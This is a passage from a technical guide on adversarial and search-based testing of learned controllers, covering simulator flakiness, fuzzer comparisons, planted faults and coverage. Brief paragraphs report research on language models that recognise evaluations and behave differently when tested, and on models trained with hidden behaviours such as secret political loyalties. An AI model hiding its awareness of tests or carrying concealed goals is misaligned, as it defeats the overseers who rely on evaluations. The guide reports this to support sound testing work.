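Retraining on searched changes greatly improved the worst case for all three robots. Hopper lost about a quarter of its ordinary performance and HalfCheetah lost 7%, while Ant's improved, mostly because of the extra training. Random changes protected HalfCheetah nearly as well and are much easier to produce. Adjusting how often disturbances occurred to how well the robot was doing reduced the loss in ordinary performance. After three times as much training, Hopper scored 98 undisturbed and 82 under searched changes. Its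 undisturbed score was 75 partway through, so the result also depends on when training stops.

### Whether the gains survive a new adversary

Ayabe and colleagues don't specify in their main text whether the new disturbances were aimed at the original controller or the retrained one. If they were aimed at the original, the retrained controller may have weaknesses that the test missed. Seyam and colleagues measured their gains on a fixed set of scenarios and did not attack the planners again after retraining them.

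The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. Earlier researchers had trained an adversary that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games by getting it to misjudge large circular groups of stones. KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, and the original adversary stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against the improved versions of KataGo. They also ran their own defence, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds.

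KataGo plays better when it searches more positions before each move, so the table includes the size of that search.

| Version of KataGo | Searches per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, adversary from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
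| After nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

The ninth-round version lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against, so testing it only on old failures would have made the problem look nearly solved. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the computing power used for that version. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same circular trick, which human players easily learn to counter. Retraining made attacks harder, as the 4% result shows, but it didn't remove the underlying weakness.

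Three versions from the middle rounds had looked more robust because the adversaries trained against them won few games. The final adversary beat all three, and Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. A low failure rate after retraining can therefore mean a better system or a worse search. To tell which, a tester can train several new adversaries from different starting points, give each at least as large a budget as the original search, and run them all against every saved version.

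## Checking whether the search can be trusted

A search can find few failures because it is weak, not because the system is good, and it can report many because the test is faulty. Most of these errors leave signs in the log, and a few extra runs can confirm them.

### When the search finds failures

| Possible fault | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible conditions | A much better system fails the same test | Run a second system or a reference solution on every failure, and tighten the condition space |
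| Simulator fault | The failure disappears on replay, or objects overlap or jump in the recording | Replay with the same seed, then try another simulator |
| Wrong scoring | A person who watches the run sees nothing wrong | Check a random sample by hand and rescore from the log |
| One failure counted many times | The failures have nearly the same conditions, or one repair removes them all | Group failures by behaviour and report the number of groups |

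Kang and colleagues screened out impossible tests by running a second, more reliable controller on each failing test. They counted a failure only if the second controller completed the task. This check also discards tests that are possible but too hard for both controllers.

A simulator can itself cause failures, because the same test doesn't always give the same result. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and parallel processes among the causes. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of the driving scenarios they ran in the CARLA simulator might give inconsistent results.

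If a glitch makes 1% of runs fail, a search of 5,000 runs on a flawless system will report about 50 failures. Replaying each failure twice removes nearly all of them, since the chance that the glitch recurs both times is 1 in 10,000. But a real failure may also be intermittent. If the system fails a test 20% of the time, it has an 11% chance of passing ten replays in a row. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) describes discarding the 1% to 5% of tests that gave inconsistent results. That is reasonable when building a data set to train a model, but a safety tester should keep such tests and report how often each one fails.

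Checking the scores takes a person's time, but a small sample is enough to catch a serious problem. If 20 failures drawn at random are all genuine, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 86% of the reported failures are genuine.

Duplicates can greatly inflate the number of failures a search reports. In one of Kang and colleagues' tasks, a search found an average of 11,945 unique crashes, counting a crash as unique if it had a different starting point or path. When they grouped the crashes by how the robot moved, they got about 13 groups. A developer can test the grouping by repairing one fault and replaying every failure. The failures that disappear probably had the same cause.

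### When the search finds none

| Possible fault | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Critic or adversary fixed early on one region | New tests are nearly identical, and other seeds settle elsewhere | Restart from several points, reserve some runs for random conditions, or reward novelty |
| Budget too small | Scores were still getting worse when the search stopped | Continue the search, or limit the claim to what the budget supports |
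| Badly shaped reward | The reward rises but failures don't become more common | Calculate the reward by hand for a few invented runs and correct it |
| Error in the search code | The search does no better than random testing on a system with known failures | Switch off one part at a time and plant faults |

An adversary can stop exploring before it reaches the system that matters. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained adversaries in a simple simulator and moved them to a detailed one. This often saved time, but some of the transferred adversaries found no failures in cases where a newly trained one did. One likely reason is that the transferred adversaries had already learned to vary their actions very little. The tester can easily log the spread of the adversary's actions, and should restart the search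 if the spread shrinks towards zero before any failure appears.

A badly shaped reward can make an adversary spend the rest of its search on a failure it never causes. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied MORLOT, an adversary that tries to make a self-driving car break six requirements. At each step, MORLOT targets whichever unbroken requirement currently gives the highest reward. Once it had broken the easy ones, it usually tried to make the car hit a fixed object such as a sign. The reward was high because the car often passed close to signs, but the car never hit one in their tests. MORLOT spent the rest of its time on this goal without breaking any other requirement.

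Giamattei and colleagues also found that MORLOT could hardly learn. It stored what it had learned in a table with one row for each exact combination of 19 measurements, and the same combination almost never occurred twice. The problem was visible in the log, which showed the table growing by nearly one row per step.

Ordinary programming errors can be just as damaging. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) examined the code of MDPFuzz, a fuzzer that keeps a pool of starting states and alters the promising ones. In one task, the pool stored references to the states instead of copies, so the stored states changed as each run progressed. The pool filled with states in which the task was already over. The program still reported failures, so its output didn't reveal the error.

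Apollo Research (2026) warns that a language model that recognises a test may behave well during it and differently in use. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

### Random testing on the same budget

The most useful check on a learned search is to compare it with random testing given the same total number of runs, including training. Suppose an adversary trains for 8,000 runs and then causes 100 failures in 1,000 test runs, while random testing causes 20 failures per 1,000. The adversary's failure rate in the test runs is five times as high, but random testing would find about 180 failures in all 9,000 runs. If the adversary found another 60 during training, its total would be 160. The totals would be equal after about 1,250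 test runs, and the adversary would lead after that. Whether it is worth training therefore depends on how many test runs the tester plans to do.

Both methods must also use the same scoring. MORLOT's developers had reported that it beat random testing, but Giamattei and colleagues found a setting that changed how the harness detected collisions. With the default setting, the random tests relied only on the calculated distance between objects, which often stayed just above zero in a real collision. MORLOT's runs also used the simulator's collision sensors. The table gives the average number of violations found in a four-hour search, over 20 repetitions.

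| Route | MORLOT | Random testing, with sensors | Random testing, distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

MORLOT's apparent advantage came entirely from the collision detection. Giamattei and colleagues then built a new adversary, which used a neural network instead of a table and was designed to cause only collisions with the car in front. It found about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer on the left turn, where it learned to earn a steady reward by bringing the two cars closer together without making them collide. Reinforcement learning can therefore beat random testing on this system, but the reward still needs to be improved.

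A second baseline is the same search with its critic or other guidance switched off. MDPFuzz originally favoured runs that passed through unusual states, and its developers had reported that this guidance helped it find more failures. Mazouni and Gotlieb rewrote the program and gave each method 5,000 tests, including the 1,000 that fill the pool, on each of seven tasks. The version without the guidance found at least as many failures on every task, and 175% more on an aircraft collision-avoidance task. The guidance also more than doubled the total running time on six of the seven tasks.

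Both versions beat random testing on six tasks and tied with it on Lunar Lander, where the controller fails about 0.5% of the time. To find out why, Mazouni and Gotlieb ran four million evenly spaced tests and mapped the failures. They were clustered, so a good search should have been able to concentrate on them. When a task has only two conditions and a fast simulator, such a map is a good way to check a search before using it on a larger task.

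### Several seeds, with the spread

One run of a search is weak evidence about the method, because the result depends on the random seed. If a search finds a failure with 30% of seeds, a tester who runs it once has a 70% chance of reporting that the system passed. Running it with nine seeds raises the chance of finding a failure to 96%.

If ten searches all find nothing, a search could still have up to a 26% chance of succeeding, at 95% confidence. The limit of about 3/N on the failure rate after N clean runs doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the tests are drawn at random from the operating distribution.

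The report should give the result for every seed, or at least the median and range. Publishing only the best seed shows what the method can do with a lucky seed, and it favours methods whose results vary widely.

### Six methods compared

In July 2026, Kang and colleagues published a comparison that includes most of these safeguards. They tested five fuzzers and random testing on controllers trained by reinforcement learning:

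- MDPFuzz alters starting conditions whose results are sensitive to small changes. Kang and colleagues used an updated version because of Mazouni and Gotlieb's findings.
- CureFuzz favours situations that a neural network predicts poorly, which suggests that they are new.
- G-Model uses a diffusion model, the kind of network often used to generate images, to produce unusual tests.
- SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if it resembles previous ones.
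- QDFuzz looks for failures that involve different kinds of behaviour.

The controllers failed 1.1% of random tests in MountainCar, 1.6% in BipedalWalker (a two-legged robot on rough ground) and 7.2% in the CARLA driving task. Each method had 12 hours per task, repeated with five seeds on the same hardware. The table gives the average number of valid crashes and, in brackets, the share of tests that produced one. The last two columns give the number of groups the crashes fall into when sorted by behaviour.

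| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA | Groups, BipedalWalker | Groups, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.6%) | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.2%) | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.3%) | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.9%) | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.8%) | 2.0 | 8.4 |
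| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.0%) | 16.4 | 4.2 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task and generally found them soonest. It found only 2% more crashes than random testing on MountainCar, but 49% more on BipedalWalker and, on average, 85% more in CARLA. The CARLA results varied so much between seeds that the 95% interval for MDPFuzz's average runs from about 92 to 490 crashes, which includes random testing's 157.

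The ranking changes when the budget is a number of tests instead of hours. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz produced a crash in 5.56% of its tests and MDPFuzz in 3.32%, but MDPFuzz ran almost three times as many tests in the same time and so found more crashes in total. Random testing came second on MountainCar by crashes per 12 hours and fifth by crashes per test. Crashes per test is the better guide for a slow simulator or a physical system, because running each test takes much longer than choosing it.

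The ranking of methods changes again when the aim is variety. In CARLA, MDPFuzz's 291 crashes formed only two groups, while random testing's 157 formed about six and G-Model's 188 about ten. On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz found crashes from the widest range of starting conditions, but they all fell into two groups by behaviour. Different methods had almost no crash-causing starting points in common, so running two methods is likely to reveal more than running one for twice as long.

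An identical result from every seed is worth investigating in any search. On BipedalWalker, CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes with each of five seeds, and Kang and colleagues had given each method 1,000 starting inputs. They report that CureFuzz discards inputs aggressively and ran out of them within eight hours. The count may therefore reflect the size of the starting set more than the controller's weaknesses.

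Kang and colleagues also retrained the BipedalWalker controller on each method's crashes and then ran all six methods against it again. When the controller had been retrained on CureFuzz's crashes, CureFuzz found as many crashes as before, and random testing found 48% more. SeqDivFuzz had found the fewest crashes, but retraining on them reduced the number that every method found, by 2% to 80%. The experiment covered only one controller and one way of retraining, but it is a good reason not to rank searches by crash counts alone.

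### Planting known faults

Nobody knows how many faults a real system has, so a tester can't directly calculate what share a search has found. Planted faults offer a way to estimate it. Someone who isn't running the search alters a copy of the system so that it fails under chosen conditions, for example by making a car ignore pedestrians when the sun is low and the road is wet. The tester then runs the search with its normal settings and budget and counts how many planted faults it finds.

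Testing the search on only a few faults gives a rough estimate of the share of such faults it would find. If it finds 8 of 10, the 95% interval for that share is about 49% to 94%. If it finds 40 of 50, the interval narrows to about 67% to 89%.

The tester should plant faults of several sizes and run both the search and random testing on them, because random testing can easily find the larger ones. In 5,000 runs, random testing has a 99% chance of hitting a fault that covers 1 in 1,000 of the condition space, but only a 5% chance of hitting one that covers 1 in 100,000. Finding the larger fault is therefore almost no evidence that the search works better than random testing.

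The planted faults should also resemble real ones. For *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) collected real faults from reinforcement-learning projects and built a tool that plants similar ones. They report that these faults can be used to distinguish strong test generators from weak ones.

Planted faults can be too easy to find, and the best evidence for this comes from ordinary software. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 years of processor time. The 16 programs in their main set contained 50 known natural bugs and 978 planted ones, including 97 of a type that may be impossible to trigger. Together, the fuzzers found 828 of the planted bugs and none of the natural ones. The planted bugs tended to lie close to the path a program normally takes, while the natural ones were further away. Machine-learning systems fail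 in different ways, so the gap may be smaller or larger for them, but a tester should treat the share of planted faults found as an optimistic estimate.

The way someone plants a fault also affects how hard it is to find. In *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties. An automated investigator had more success with models trained on documents about the behaviour than with models trained on demonstrations of it.

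Planting a fault in a model doesn't always work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered model. Only 7 passed. If a tester plants ten faults and two have no effect, a search that finds the other eight will wrongly appear to have missed two. It is therefore important to test each fault's trigger before the search begins.

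### Combinatorial coverage

A tester whose search found nothing should also ask which conditions it tried. Combinatorial coverage divides each condition into levels and measures how many combinations of levels appear in the tests:

$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{combinations that appear in the tests}}{\text{all possible combinations}}$

Two-way coverage is the fraction of level combinations, counted over every pair of conditions, that the tests include. For example, three conditions with four levels each form three pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations, for a total of 48. If the tests include every combination of two levels of the first condition, one of the second and three of the third, they cover 2 + 6 + 3 = 11 of the 48, or 0.23.

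Freeman and colleagues illustrate the measure with two sets of artificial radio signals, each containing 1,100,000 samples.

| Condition | Expected in use | Narrow set | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre frequency | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Bandwidth | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 5 to 25 | 5 to 20 | 5 to 25 |
| Two-way coverage | | 0.175 | 1.0 |

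The narrow set misses more than four fifths of the pairs despite its size, and adding another million samples from the same ranges wouldn't help. Measuring coverage can reveal the same problem in a search. If an adversary has made 50,000 runs and covered 0.175 of the pairs, it has probably settled in one region, and the missing pairs show where to test next.

Freeman and colleagues also measure the share of combinations in one set that are missing from another. In their example, a model did worse on test signals whose pairs were all missing from its training data. A tester can use the same measure to compare the search log with records from real use.

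Full coverage doesn't rule out failures. Suppose fog, glare and rain can each be on or off. Four tests cover every pair of settings: all three off, fog with glare, fog with rain, and glare with rain. These tests miss any failure that needs all three on. Three-way coverage would catch it but could miss a failure that needs four conditions. A single test also counts as covering a combination of levels, even if the system fails in most of the range those levels include. And a test counts even if the harness scored it incorrectly.

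### Cheap and detailed simulators

A search in a simple simulator can report failures that wouldn't happen in a detailed one and miss failures that would. Missed failures are more dangerous because a few runs in the detailed simulator can expose a false failure, while a missed one may never be found.

Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer developed a way to test whether failures found in a simple simulator that needs little compute also occur in a detailed one. In a pedestrian-crossing scenario, they first trained an adversary to cause a collision in the simple simulator. They then replayed its actions in the detailed simulator and started training an adversary there ten steps before the end, where it had little left to learn. Each time it caused a collision, they moved the starting point four steps earlier, until it could cause one from the beginning. If it caused no collision from five starting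 points in a row, they rejected the original failure as an artifact of the simple simulator.

The table compares this with training from scratch in the detailed simulator. It counts simulation steps, because many of the runs start partway through.

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Detailed steps, from scratch | Detailed steps, with the cheap failure | Cheap steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
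| Numbers rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| No filtering of sensor noise | 44,800 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| Much simpler perception | 135,000 | 6,330 | 100,000 |

The method saved between 66% and 95% of the detailed simulation steps. In the first three cases, the adversary also kept what it had learned in the less detailed simulator. Without that earlier learning, it needed 13,320 to 19,760 detailed steps, still a saving of more than half.

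However, the simpler steps also take time. In the noise-filtering case, using 112,000 of them saved 42,050 detailed steps, so the method saves time overall only if a simpler step takes less than 38% as long as a detailed one. The figures also come from single searches, with no report of how much results vary between seeds, so the exact percentages may not repeat.

In a final demonstration, they found a failure in NVIDIA's DriveSim, a commercial simulator, in 4,060 steps and 10 hours. At that speed, 44,800 steps would take about 110 hours, but they didn't run a search from scratch in DriveSim for comparison.

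Starting from failures found in the simpler simulator makes the search less likely to find failures that exist only in the detailed one. For example, if the simpler simulator has no camera, it can't reveal a collision caused by glare. It makes sense to reserve some runs of the detailed simulator for a search that starts from scratch.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) chooses between a fast simulator and a detailed one for each test. It first runs a sample of tests in both and trains a model to predict whether they will agree on pass or fail. During the search, a test runs in the fast simulator if the model predicts agreement and in the detailed one otherwise. In three driving scenarios, this found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as using only the detailed simulator, with 31% fewer detailed runs. Choosing the simulator at random didn't produce the same gain.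 The fast simulators were only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the detailed ones, so much of the benefit depends on knowing when to trust them. The runs used to train the model should be counted in the total simulation budget.

Agreement between simulators also helps in judging a single failure. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) argues that results should be more reliable when two simulators agree on them. Agreement is stronger evidence when the simulators were built separately, since two that use the same tyre model can be wrong in the same way.

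### When to stop, and what to report

The tester should choose the stopping rule before the search begins. Suppose two equally good methods compete over up to ten seeds, and the tester stops as soon as the favoured one has won more seeds than it has lost. The favoured method will get ahead at some point about 75% of the time, so this rule makes it look better than it is. Fixing the number of seeds in advance avoids this problem.

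When to stop searching depends on the tester's goal. If the tester only needs to know whether any failure exists, the search can stop at the first one that survives replay and the other checks. If the goal is to find every kind of failure, the tester can estimate how many kinds remain from the number seen only once. For example, if three kinds have each appeared once in 1,000 random tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is roughly 3 in 1,000. This estimate holds only for random tests, because an adversary that keeps returning to one region will stop finding new kinds while many remain elsewhere.

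A search that finds nothing should at least have used its full planned budget with every seed. Planted faults help to set that budget. If the search usually needs 8,000 runs to find the smallest planted fault that matters, stopping at 2,000 is too early. If the search is still finding worse scores when the budget runs out, the tester should extend it or report it as unfinished.

Published descriptions often leave out details that change the result. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that MDPFuzz's code used different settings from those its developers confirmed for their experiments, and the published paper gave no settings at all. A test report should include:

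- the condition space, the score, the failure limit and any rules that exclude tests
- the versions of the system, simulator, scorer and search code, with all settings
- what access the testers had to the system
- the total number of runs and hours, including those spent on training the adversary and critic
- the result for every seed, and for random testing on the same budget
- how many failures survived replay and a check by a person, and how many distinct groups they form
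- which planted faults the search found and missed, and how large each one was
- the coverage reached, with the levels used to calculate it
- which failures appeared in a detailed simulator or on the real system
- the stopping rule, when the tester chose it, and any later change

The Department of Defense also asks for a clear account of each failure's cause and the steps needed to reproduce the failure. A developer who doubts a failure can use those steps to run it again.
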